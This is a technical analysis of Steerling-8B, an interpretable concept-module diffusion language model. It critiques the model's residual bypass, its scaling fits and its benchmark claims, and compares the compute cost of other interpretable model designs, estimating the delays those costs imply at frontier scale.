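Guide Labs found no existing concept list suitable for a large text corpus, so it built one with language models. A 24-billion-parameter model tagged 44 million short passages with phrases describing their subject, purpose and tone, producing about 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had the model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. That left 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them about content. A 0.6-billion-parameter model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text.

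People therefore chose neither the concepts nor their names, though they did check a sample. Nine annotators saw only the most characteristic words of each of 100 concepts. They said the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, raters scored names without knowing who had written them. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names written by people. The labels on individual passages are less reliable. A language model rated how well they fitted, and the average was 2.94 on a five-point scale where 3 means "moderately present".

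Producing the labels took fairly little compute. Running a 0.6-billion-parameter model over 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 2% of the 7.6 × 10²² used to train Steerling-8B.

### The concept module

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, a mask hides some of the tokens and the model predicts them from the rest. To write text, the model starts with a block of 64 masked tokens, fills them in gradually in any order, and moves on to the next block. Guide Labs preferred this to the usual left-to-right design partly because a model trained with masks can process an input with a word missing, which lets a user test how much each word of a prompt affected the output.

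The concept module sits between the trunk and the output layer. For each token position it works as follows:

1. The trunk produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. A "known" head gives each of the 33,732 labelled concepts a probability. An "unknown" head does the same for 101,196 further concepts that have no labels, and whose meaning the network settles during training.
3. Every concept has its own embedding, a vector as long as h. The module multiplies each embedding by the concept's probability and adds up the results, which gives one vector k for the known concepts and another vector u for the unknown ones.
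4. The module subtracts both from the hidden state. What remains is the residual, ε = h − k − u.
5. The output layer receives the sum k + u + ε.

The output layer is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from individual concepts and the residual. For example, a score of 9 for the word "plaintiff" might consist of 2 points from "legal language", 1 from other known concepts, 5 from unknown concepts and 1 from the residual.

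To keep such explanations short, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each position. Only the known concepts resemble the bottleneck in a bird classifier, since the unknown concepts and the residual are bypass channels.

### Four losses with equal weights

Madsen and colleagues train the network on the sum of four losses:

- *Language modelling.* The usual loss for predicting hidden tokens, computed from the output of the concept module.
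- *Concept.* The labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. The loss therefore combines the token probabilities into the probability that the concept occurs at least once, 1 − Π(1 − k_t), where k_t is the concept's probability at token t. If each of 100 tokens has a 1% probability of expressing "legal language", the passage has a 63% probability.
- *Reconstruction.* The unknown concepts should add up to whatever part of the hidden state the correctly labelled known concepts leave unexplained.
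- *Independence.* The vectors k and u should be uncorrelated, so that the unknown concepts don't repeat what the known ones already express.

Each loss has a weight of 1.0, a simple case of scalarization, but equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. The concept loss is an average over 33,732 concepts, so a single concept has a weight of about 0.00003. In the finished model, the whole concept loss is 0.002, while the language-modelling loss is about 2.7. The study's ablations, which change one part of the design at a time, don't vary the weights, so they don't measure how much a stronger concept loss would reduce the model's capability.

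The reconstruction and independence losses update only the unknown head, because training stops their gradients before they reach the trunk. Gradients from the concept loss do reach the trunk, so that loss could still interfere with language modelling there.

The concept heads are unreliable early in training, so a technique called teacher forcing often replaces the known head's predictions with the true labels. In the main run, the probability of replacement fell from 100% to 50%, and a shorter second stage reduced it to zero. In a test on a smaller model, the probability fell to zero during the first stage. Capability stayed the same, but the concepts' embeddings matched their names much less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7.

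### What the residual does

The residual is whatever k and u fail to explain, so adding it back restores the original hidden state exactly:

k + u + (h − k − u) = h.

Suppose h is (3, 1), the known concepts contribute (1, 0) and the unknown ones (1, 2). The residual is then (1, −1), and the three add up to (3, 1). If the known head's output were badly wrong, say (−5, 4), the residual would become (7, −5) and the sum would still be (3, 1), so the next-token prediction would not change.

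When Steerling-8B writes text, its output layer receives the same input as it would without the concept module. The module splits up the prediction but doesn't limit it. This makes the explanation algebraically exact, but it would be just as exact with any other list of concepts, even a random or incomplete one.

Training differs slightly because dropout randomly removes part of the residual, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% in the second stage. Teacher forcing may also disturb the sum, depending on how the software handles the residual when it swaps in true labels. Training therefore somewhat favors useful concepts, because the full residual isn't always available.

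Madsen and colleagues tested models with 1.5-billion-parameter trunks and no residual, so the output layer received only k + u. Validation loss was higher from the start than with a residual, and it stayed much higher. Accuracy was about 0.31 instead of 0.36 on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings for a short passage. Guessing scores 0.25, so the model without a residual lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. The researchers kept the residual, partly because they didn't know how this gap would grow in larger models.

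This ablation is the study's best evidence of how much capability a language model loses when it has to depend on its concepts. It probably understates the loss from using named concepts alone, since the model could still use 101,196 unnamed ones. But some of the loss may come from the model's design. To save memory, the researchers stored the unnamed concepts' embeddings in a compressed form with rank 256, so together they could span only 256 of the hidden state's 2,304 dimensions. In a separate test, uncompressed embeddings raised the concepts' share of the output, as Madsen and colleagues measure it, from about 0.80 to 0.90. A model with uncompressed embeddings might therefore have lost less without the residual.

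Teacher forcing may also have hurt the model without a residual. For the unknown concepts, training substitutes a "true" value equal to everything the known labels don't explain. When training substitutes the values for both known and unknown concepts, they add up to h, so this model sometimes had a full bypass during training that it would lack in use.

Guide Labs' earlier announcements were more favourable. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described a module with no residual, in which every prediction had to go through known or unknown concepts. They trained models in three sizes with and without the module, and reported that the accuracy curves almost overlapped. They called interpretability a "fixed tax". The later ablation is hard to reconcile with this result. The post describes a separate embedding for every unknown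 concept and doesn't mention compression, which may partly explain the difference.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the known and unknown concepts together nearly reproduce the hidden state, but it doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute. It also doesn't show that a model could have learned equally well without the residual, because this model had used one throughout training and dropout had prepared it for losing part of it.

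### The matched comparison

Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the concept module in two families, one that predicts text from left to right and one that uses diffusion. All the concept models kept the residual, so the comparison measures how much concept training, dropout and the module's own computation reduce capability, but not how much a bottleneck would.

They trained models of four to six sizes at each of four compute budgets. Across the study, the trunks ranged from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. For each budget they estimated the lowest loss any size could reach, then fitted a power law to the four estimates. They used a second fit to all the runs to estimate the loss floor.

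| Model | Loss exponent | Loss floor, nats | 90% interval for the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

The "fixed offset" is a shift in the exponents, not a fixed gap in loss. With exponents of −0.060 and −0.070, the ratio of the concept model's loss to the ordinary model's shrinks by 2.3% for every tenfold increase in compute. For the diffusion pair, it shrinks by 4.3%. If a concept model began with a loss 10% higher, its loss would match the ordinary model's after about 14,000 times more compute in the first pair and 150 times more in the diffusion pair, and would fall below it with further compute.

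Guide Labs does not claim that concept models will outperform other models in this way. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes to the smallest models, in which the concept module is too large relative to the trunk. Their formula for training compute can be used to check how much this could matter. The table shows the module's extra compute per token and the expected increase in loss from having that much less compute for everything else, using the exponent of −0.06.

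| Trunk size | Extra compute per token | Expected increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 191% | 6.6% |
| 200 million | 31% | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | 0.6% |
| 8 billion | 3.5% | 0.2% |

The explanation is plausible, because a penalty that shrinks like this would make the concept models appear to improve faster than ordinary ones even if concept training had no other effect. It also suggests that the module's compute is almost negligible at 8 billion parameters, provided the concept list doesn't grow with the model.

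The loss floors are another sign that the fits are unreliable. Both models in a pair learn from the same kind of text, and with the residual in place the concept module doesn't limit what the trunk can express, so the floors should be about the same. Instead, adding concepts appears to lower them by about 0.7 nats, probably because the curve was fitted to oversized small models. The intervals are wide and overlap in both pairs.

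The compute budgets that Madsen and colleagues list span a factor of 17 for the ordinary models and 31 for the concept models, not the three orders of magnitude they describe. All the runs used the same learning rate, regardless of model size. For diffusion models, the exponent also depends on how researchers estimate the loss. Four methods applied to the same ordinary models gave values from −0.039 to −0.071, a wider spread than the difference in exponent between the models with and without concepts.

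The study's table of fits gives exponents and floors but not the loss gap at equal compute, which is needed to calculate a compute multiplier. With a full bypass and a low weight on each concept, concept training didn't produce a penalty that visibly grew over the range tested. The results don't establish that the offset is fixed, and they provide little evidence about models that have to use their concepts.

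Madsen and colleagues also used the small concept models to predict Steerling-8B's loss. The fit with a loss floor predicted 2.61 nats, and the measured value was 2.72. A simple power law was much less accurate, predicting 2.25. At an exponent of −0.06, the 0.11-nat error of the better fit corresponds to roughly a factor of two in compute, so the prediction is too rough to detect a 20% or 50% increase in the compute needed. There is also no ordinary 8-billion-parameter model to compare Steerling-8B with.

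Guide Labs chose diffusion partly for interpretability, so a broader accounting might include any reduction in capability from that choice. Comparing the two models in the diffusion pair can't reveal such a reduction, because both use diffusion. Their losses can't be compared directly with those of the left-to-right models either, because the loss is exact for the left-to-right models but an estimated upper bound for the diffusion models.

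### How much goes through named concepts

The study's main measure of whether the model uses its concepts is "concept contribution". For a given token, it divides the sizes of the known and unknown contributions by the sizes of all three:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|).

Steerling-8B averages 0.876. The formula counts contributions from both named and unnamed concepts, whether they raise or lower the score, so this number is not the share of a prediction that named concepts explain. The three invented cases below all have a concept contribution of 90%.

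| Known | Unknown | Residual | Token's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| 4.5 | −4.5 | 1 | 1 |

The measure doesn't distinguish between the three cases. Named concepts account for most of the score in the first case and a tenth of it in the second. In the third, the known and unknown contributions cancel out, and the residual accounts for the whole score.

One would also expect the reconstruction loss to produce a high concept contribution, because it trains the unknown head to reproduce everything the labelled concepts leave out. Even if the labelled concepts were useless, a good enough unknown head could push concept contribution close to 1. Madsen and colleagues found that concept contribution rises with model size, and they count this as evidence that interpretability improves with scale, but the rise may only mean that larger models are better at reconstructing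 their own hidden states.

The release announcement reports that Steerling-8B detects the named concepts with an area under the ROC curve of 96.2%. Like a successful probe, this result shows that the hidden state contains information about the concepts, but not that the model's predictions depend on it.

"Known concept alignment" comes closer. For each concept, a language model rates the tokens whose scores the concept raises most, from 1 to 5, on how well they match its name. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77, where 3 means that the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 that they mostly do. No loss in the main run trained this property directly, so the score is fairly good evidence that many of the embeddings mean roughly what their names suggest, though leakage is still possible.

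The concept loss of 0.002 is less impressive than it looks, because almost all the correct answers are "absent", which makes a low average error easy to achieve. The labelling model assigned about 8 concepts to each passage in a test set. If the validation labels are about as sparse, a model that gave every concept the same low probability, regardless of the text, would have a loss of about 0.0023.

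### The two heads became entangled

Splitting a prediction between known and unknown concepts is informative only if the two kinds of concept represent different things. If an unknown concept means nearly the same as the known concept "legal language", credit for predicting the word "plaintiff" could shift between them without changing the prediction. The contribution the model reports for "legal language" would then be partly arbitrary.

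The independence loss measures this overlap, and lower values are better. It stayed low for the first two-thirds of the main training run, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two simultaneous changes. The average share of masked tokens was climbing from 20% to 80%, which left the model less visible text to use. Teacher forcing had also become less frequent, so the output layer depended more on the heads' own predictions. The same settings had caused no visible problem in small models.

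The second training stage used evenly spread masking rates and added a penalty for overlap between the known concepts and the residual. The independence loss fell from 1.91 to 1.55. It rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning, which trains the model to answer requests. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may differ more between a question and its answer than between neighbouring passages of ordinary text, but they didn't test this.

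They also present the value of 1.55 as better than expected, because a fit based on compute alone had predicted 2.16. A second fit, which took model size and training tokens into account separately, matched the small diffusion models more closely and predicted 0.62. The overlap in Steerling-8B was 2.5 times that second prediction. Even a low value would not have proved independence, because the measure detects only linear relationships.

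### Critics and steering

An online discussion post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that the design is basically a sparse autoencoder placed before the output layer, with an extra loss that matches some of its features to labels. It warns that this might make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

The comparison is largely right, because a sparse autoencoder also splits a hidden state into many features and a remainder, and adding the remainder back leaves the network's output unchanged. One difference is that Guide Labs trained the module along with the trunk, so the concept loss and dropout could shape the hidden state. It is unclear whether they shaped it much, given the low weight on each concept.

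Steering experiments give some evidence on whether concepts causally affect the model's output. The researchers added a concept's embedding to the hidden states in several layers and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on its quality. After the main training run, steering raised the average concept score from 0.03 to 1.07. Describing the concept in the prompt gave a concept score of 0.91 and much better text, with a quality score of 1.59 compared with 0.97 for steering. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength, and most of these were rare.

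Guide Labs then added short phases of steering practice to the second stage, training the model to activate an injected concept and to favour words associated with it. The concept score rose to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06. A matched test on 10 billion tokens showed no loss of capability from the practice. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 52.0% without it and 51.9% with it.

These results show that the embeddings can influence the output, which answers part of the criticism. But pushing a model hard toward "legal language" doesn't show whether it normally relies on that concept to predict "plaintiff". A better test would be to set one concept's contribution to zero while holding the residual fixed, then compare the effect with that of removing an unknown concept or a random direction of the same size. The residual would have to stay fixed because recalculating it after the change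 would cancel the edit completely.

### Scores against other models

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, before and after instruction tuning. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent.

| Model | Before tuning, seven benchmarks | After tuning, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
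| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before tuning, Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the other models, close to the 10% that Madsen and colleagues report. After tuning, it scores 26% below. They describe both results as competitive, given that every other model used 2 to 16 times more training compute.

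Neither gap shows whether training through concepts reduces capability, because Steerling-8B was also trained with less compute. At an exponent of −0.06, 16 times more compute lowers the loss by about 15%, so the other models should do better even if concepts don't reduce capability at all. An ordinary model trained with Steerling-8B's compute and data might have scored 52 or 58, and these comparisons can't distinguish between the two.

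Differences in training data also have a large effect. Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek on average mainly because of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which it scores 44.4% against 13.1% and 17.4%. Its GSM8K score was 14.0% before the second training stage added more mathematics. Without the two mathematics benchmarks, its average is 61.8%, below LLaMA2's 64.0% and DeepSeek's 64.3%.

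Some of the model's weaknesses came from how masking was used in training, not from concepts. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model lost about a quarter of its peak score during the main training run as the masking became heavier. In a short test starting from the end of that run, evenly spread masking rates brought MMLU to 41.6%, while continued heavy masking left it at 28.0%. That 13.6-point difference is larger than the gap between Steerling-8B's average and most of the other models' averages. The finished model reached 46.4%, and nobody knows how it would have scored without the heavy masking in the main run.

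LLaDA, also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, is the closest match in design and scores 10 points higher before tuning. Its training also used more compute and different data. The other models' scores come mostly from their own developers, who may have used different test procedures.

Comparing Steerling-8B with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on the same text with the same schedules would remove most of these differences. Training that model would take a lot of compute, because the main run for Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours. Comparing benchmark scores for matched pairs of models with 3 or 5 billion parameters would take less compute and still be informative, especially with a third model trained without the residual.

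## What other interpretable language models cost, and what that suggests at larger scale

The paired models behind Steerling-8B show how fast loss falls with compute, but not how much extra compute the concepts require to reach a given loss. Other teams have built interpretable language models under different constraints, and a few report enough to calculate this compute multiplier. Some of these models must represent concepts that people named in advance. Others have a restricted structure, such as having most connections removed, and people work out afterwards what the remaining parts mean. A structural constraint avoids the risk of an incomplete concept list, but the resulting features may not be ones people care about.

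### Models with named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents one design for classifying text and another for writing it. The classifier has a strict bottleneck. ChatGPT wrote 208 to 476 concepts for each of four datasets, and a sentence-embedding model scored how similar each text was to each concept. A small language model, RoBERTa, learned to predict those scores, and a linear layer turned its predictions into a class. Accuracy was on average 3.8 points below that of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. Correcting the scores before training reduced the gap to 0.2 points.

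However, the correction uses the class label. ChatGPT wrote the concepts separately for each class, and the correction sets a concept's score to zero whenever the text belongs to a different class. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative restaurant reviews, a positive review that complains about the price gets a zero for "overpriced". So when the network learns to predict the several hundred concept scores, it is partly learning to predict the class. The 3.8-point gap is probably a better guide to how much performance a model loses when its concepts describe the text, although noise in the uncorrected scores may account for some of it.

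The text-writing model starts from Llama3-8B (8 billion parameters). Its concepts are the dataset's labels, such as "sports news". These labels alone can't determine the next word, so the model also has a bypass around them. During training, a small classifier learns to predict the concept from the bypass, while the bypass learns to prevent this. This adversarial step increases the concepts' influence on the text. When the researchers switched a concept on by hand, the text matched it 76% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 21% to 69% without the step.

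Sun and colleagues describe their model's performance as within 1% of an ordinary model's, which is true of how accurately it recognises concepts but not of the text it writes. They used the original Llama3-8B to measure the perplexity of the generated text, which is lower when the text is more predictable.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuned model | Concept model | Concept model without the adversarial step |
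|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84.7 | 116.2 | 59.2 |
| Business reviews | 6.6 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| News | 12.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 41.5 | 37.6 | 35.1 |

The concept model's text had higher perplexity on three of the four datasets, and the adversarial step explains the increase only for film reviews. The researchers consider such differences unimportant because text that isn't fluent can score around 500. The perplexity of generated text is also a poor measure of lost capability, since dull, repetitive text can score low. It doesn't show how well the model predicts text written by people, so these scores can't be converted into an equivalent amount of compute.

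In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024), Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues trained concept models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model fills in hidden ones as a masked language model fills in hidden words. The model has 718 concepts, such as how strongly the protein repels water, and an unlabelled vector at each position that serves as a bypass. Two of the researchers, Ismail and Adebayo, later worked on Steerling-8B.

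The paper concludes that interpretability does not compromise performance, but its evidence is thin. The closest baselines were trained on the same data and received concepts as extra inputs. On 10,000 antibodies, the concept model with 24 million parameters had a perplexity of 4.29, compared with 4.07 and 4.57 for the two baselines. At 150 million parameters it had 3.20, against 2.62 and 2.74, which is 0.16 to 0.20 nats worse. The baselines had an unfair advantage, because some of the concept values they received came from the true sequence. There are no such baselines above 150 million parameters. The concept model's perplexity went from 2.48 at 650 million parameters to 2.50 at 3 billion, while a family of ordinary protein models from another team improved from 3.41 to 3.01. One antibody dataset is not enough to tell whether the concept model had stopped improving with size.

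In this design the concepts can't do much of the predicting. The model computes one set of concept values for the whole protein, and its linear output layer adds the same concept contribution at every position, so any difference between the predictions for positions 40 and 41 must come from the bypass. The concepts can still favour water-repelling amino acids across the whole protein, which is useful for control. Changing a concept by hand altered the intended property about three times as much as in the baselines. But a small loss in capability in this model wouldn't imply a small loss in one that has to predict through its concepts.

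### Models with a readable structure

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave each word 16 fixed "sense vectors". One vector for "science" favours the word "fiction", and another favours "replication" and "citation". To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij · C(x_j)_ℓ,

where C(x_j)_ℓ is sense ℓ of word j and α is its weight at position i. The vectors don't depend on context, so editing one has a predictable effect wherever the word occurs. Nobody names the senses in advance. An ordinary transformer computes the weights, and its reasons for choosing them are as hard to read as in any other network.

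A Backpack with 170 million parameters, 124 million of them in that transformer, matched the loss of a 124-million-parameter transformer trained on the same 52 billion tokens. If compute is proportional to parameters, the compute multiplier is about 1.4. Hewitt and colleagues also call the extra parameters a tax. Their smaller pairs suggest that it might grow:

| Transformer / Backpack parameters | Perplexity on web text | Accuracy on a grammar test |
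|---|---|---|
| 30 million / 40 million | 34.4 / 31.5 | 77.8% / 75.6% |
| 70 million / 100 million | 24.5 / 23.5 | 80.4% / 76.2% |
| 124 million / 170 million | 20.2 / 20.1 | 81.9% / 76.3% |

The Backpack is larger than its partner by a similar proportion in each row, between 33% and 43%. But as the models grow, its advantage in loss falls from 0.09 nats to almost nothing, and its deficit in grammar grows from 2.2 points to 5.6. On these two measures the penalty increases with size, though three small pairs can't establish a trend, and the largest Backpack did better than its partner at predicting the last word of a passage.

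The performance loss also depends heavily on how tight the constraint is. In a shorter test of the middle-sized Backpack, perplexity was 38.6 with one sense per word, 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64.

The weight-sparse transformers from OpenAI have a much tighter constraint. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without exceeding a set loss. The parts left were about 16 times smaller than the parts left in ordinary models with the same loss on code.

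The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and nine connections. Another circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers therefore expected very long lists to dilute the signal and mislead the model, and they did. Very long lists also misled ordinary models of similar capability. A list of active concepts would not have revealed this weakness. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights have a meaning of their own, unlike those in ordinary models.

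Multiplying by zero may account for much of the 100 to 1,000 times more compute that these models need. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), which studies sparsity as a way to save compute rather than to aid interpretation, uses the scaling law

L = A · F(S) · N^(−α) + B · D^(−β) + E,

where S is the share of weights set to zero, N the number of nonzero weights, D the number of tokens, E the loss floor, and F(S) a factor equal to 1 for an ordinary network. If the developer balances N and D optimally, it follows that the sparse network needs F(S)^(1/α) times the compute to reach the same loss, counting only operations on nonzero weights. Ordinary hardware also multiplies the zeros, which raises the multiplier to

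F(S)^(1/α) / (1 − S).

When only one weight in a thousand remains, dividing by 1 − S alone gives a factor of 1,000. A total factor of 100 to 1,000 could therefore mean that the sparse network learns at least as much per useful operation as an ordinary one. This is speculative, since the law may not hold at such extreme sparsity.

Hardware makes it hard to avoid the wasted work. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the more flexible units that can skip zeros. Gao and colleagues argue that even a specially designed chip could not close the gap, because it would need extra space to route each weight individually. They think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability, but hope to get them to the level of GPT-3.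 They also report preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two. Researchers could then study the sparse model while users continued to run the ordinary one, which would add to research expenses without making the users' model less capable.

Limiting how many neurons are active at once seems to cost far less. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) fits the loss of small language models as

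L = c · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

where M sets the width of the feedforward layers and K how many of their neurons can be active. Halving K raises the loss by about 1%, and making the layers about 31% wider would cancel the increase. If the exponent of −0.06 from larger models applied, each halving would correspond to a compute multiplier of 1.2. The constraint is also weaker, because a neuron that is rarely active can still have hundreds of connections.

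### The costs side by side

| Design | What is constrained | Bypass | Scale tested | Cost against the baseline | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, Sun and colleagues | 208 to 476 named concepts | No | RoBERTa-base | 0.2 points of accuracy, or 3.8 without the correction | Unknown |
| Text writer, Sun and colleagues | Dataset labels as concepts | Yes | 8 billion parameters | Perplexity of generated text from 9% lower to 97% higher | Unknown |
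| Protein model, Ismail and colleagues | 718 named concepts | Yes | Up to 3 billion, with matched data up to 150 million | 0.16 to 0.20 nats at 150 million, against baselines given extra inputs | Unknown |
| Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues | 33,732 named concepts | Yes | 8 billion, with pairs at smaller sizes | Loss gap at equal compute not reported | About 1.04 from the module's own computation |
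| Backpack, Hewitt and colleagues | Structure: fixed vectors for each word | Not applicable | 170 million | 37% more parameters for the same loss | About 1.4 |
| Activation-sparse, *Sparse Transformer* | Structure: active neurons | Not applicable | Small models | About 1% more loss per halving | About 1.2 per halving |
| Weight-sparse, Gao and colleagues | Structure: connections | Not applicable | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | 100 to 1,000 |

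All the multipliers based on measured performance come from structural constraints. The models that generate text or proteins through named concepts all have a bypass around those concepts, and the only strict bottleneck in the table is a classifier with at most 14 classes. These results don't show how much compute a large language model would need if it had to predict every word from concepts that people had named.

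A 2026 survey of interpretable language models by Gao and colleagues lists several newer designs. CoCoMix trains a model to predict features from a sparse autoencoder alongside the next token. Codebook Features replaces hidden states with combinations of vectors from a learned set, and MONET divides the network into very many small, specialised parts. The survey doesn't report how much capability these designs lose, and it notes that researchers have tested most such designs only at small or moderate scale.

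### From compute to months

A multiplier is easier to judge as a delay. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates that the research group updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A developer who needs m times the compute and whose budget grows at that rate has to wait

12 · ln m / ln 5 months.

For the Backpack's multiplier of 1.4, ln m is 0.336 and ln 5 is 1.609, so the delay is 12 × 0.336 / 1.609, or about 2.5 months. The last column shows the delay if growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing.

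| Compute multiplier | Delay at 5-fold growth | Delay at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 9 days | 16 days |
| 1.4 | 2.5 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 5.2 months | 9.1 months |
| 100 | 34 months | 60 months |
| 1,000 | 52 months | 90 months |

Epoch AI has given a 90% interval of four- to sixfold a year for the growth rate, so a multiplier of 100 would mean a delay of 31 to 40 months. Better training methods would shorten all these delays if they worked equally well for constrained models.

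The calculation also covers only training. A developer who waited four years to train a weight-sparse model would still need the same multiple of compute every time someone used it.

### Reasons to expect a small tax

Rudin argues that an interpretable model is probably among the many that fit the data almost equally well. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set, defined as every model whose loss is within some small ε of the best. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such sets are large in practice and that their members can differ greatly in structure, so a constraint might guide training toward a readable member with little loss of capability. They use the argument mainly to criticise explanations made after training, which describe one arbitrary member of the set. With a fixed concept list, every training run at least uses the same vocabulary.

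But a set of models can be large and varied without containing one that uses a particular list of concepts. The models in the set are also only almost equally good, and even a 1% higher loss takes about 18% more compute to undo. Finding an interpretable model takes extra work too, as Rudin grants. The Rashomon argument is a good reason not to assume that interpretability must greatly reduce capability, but it can't be used to estimate the reduction.

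The argument from overhead is more concrete. Steerling-8B's concept module makes up 4% of its parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect that share to fall below 1% at frontier scale if the concept list stays fixed. But a more capable model may need a longer list, and they hope to reach millions of concepts. By their formula, a million named concepts would add about 94% to the training compute per token at 8 billion parameters.

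Larger models could use longer lists of concepts, though. The module's share of the parameters stays constant if the number of concepts grows in proportion to the network's width times its number of layers. Making a network ten times wider and ten times deeper gives it about 1,000 times the parameters and room for 100 times the concepts, or 3.4 million, at the same 4%. It is unknown whether that would be enough. The 4% also excludes interference with the main task, which may or may not shrink as models grow.

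Labelling is no longer a serious obstacle. Sun and colleagues calculated that asking a language model about each concept in each text of their largest dataset would take 267 million queries. Their embedding model labelled the dataset in about 1.6 hours. Running a labelling model with N_label parameters over the training text takes about 2 · N_label operations per token, while training a model with N parameters takes about 6N. Labelling therefore increases training compute by a fraction N_label / (3N), which is a few percent for Steerling-8B. Even a labelling model as large as the model being trained would add only a third.

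Cheap labels can still be wrong or incomplete. A small labelling model can't mark concepts it doesn't recognise, and these may include the ones that matter most in a frontier model. Using the previous generation's best model as the labeller would help, and based on the formula, developers could probably afford it.

### Reasons to expect a large one

A very capable model may use concepts that people don't have. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI raise the possibility that such models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, the accuracy ceiling of a strict bottleneck would reduce performance more as models became more capable.

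A bypass would let the model keep those concepts but make the explanation worse. People could also learn new concepts by inspecting unnamed features, working out what they track and adding them to the list. This seems plausible for some features, but people would have to keep up with the model. If they didn't, the developer would have to choose each year between a larger bypass and a larger loss of capability.

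The experiments also used far less compute than frontier training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though newer models may have exceeded that. Steerling-8B used about 6,600 times less. The actual comparison comes from the paired models, the largest of which used about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1.6 million times less. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would take almost nine years to increase that much.

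Small errors in a scaling exponent add up over such a distance. The 90% intervals for the left-to-right pair extend about 0.002 on either side of each exponent. An error of 0.002 in just one of them, extrapolated over a factor of 1.6 million, changes the predicted ratio of the two losses by

(1.6 × 10⁶)^0.002 ≈ 1.03.

A 3% change in loss corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in compute. So even if the two curves keep their shape up to the frontier, the data can't distinguish a compute multiplier of 1 from one of 1.6.

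The best reply is that scaling laws have often held over long ranges, and that a constraint may change only the constant in front. In the law from *When Data Is Scarce*, for example, sparsity leaves the compute exponent unchanged, so the multiplier is the same at every budget. This follows from the form of the equation, as it does in the law for multilingual models, and the Backpack results give a small reason not to rely on it. With exponents known to the same precision, a matched pair at Steerling-8B's scale would reduce the factor of 1.6 to about 1.3.

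Interpretable language models have been tested least on long chains of reasoning. Sun and colleagues generated samples of 100 tokens, the weight-sparse models chose between two possible next tokens, and Steerling-8B's training stopped before reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason at length. A loss of accuracy too small to notice in a single prediction could matter a lot over many. If a task takes 1,000 steps and any mistake makes it fail, a model that gets 99.9% of steps right succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.8%, it succeeds 14% of the time.

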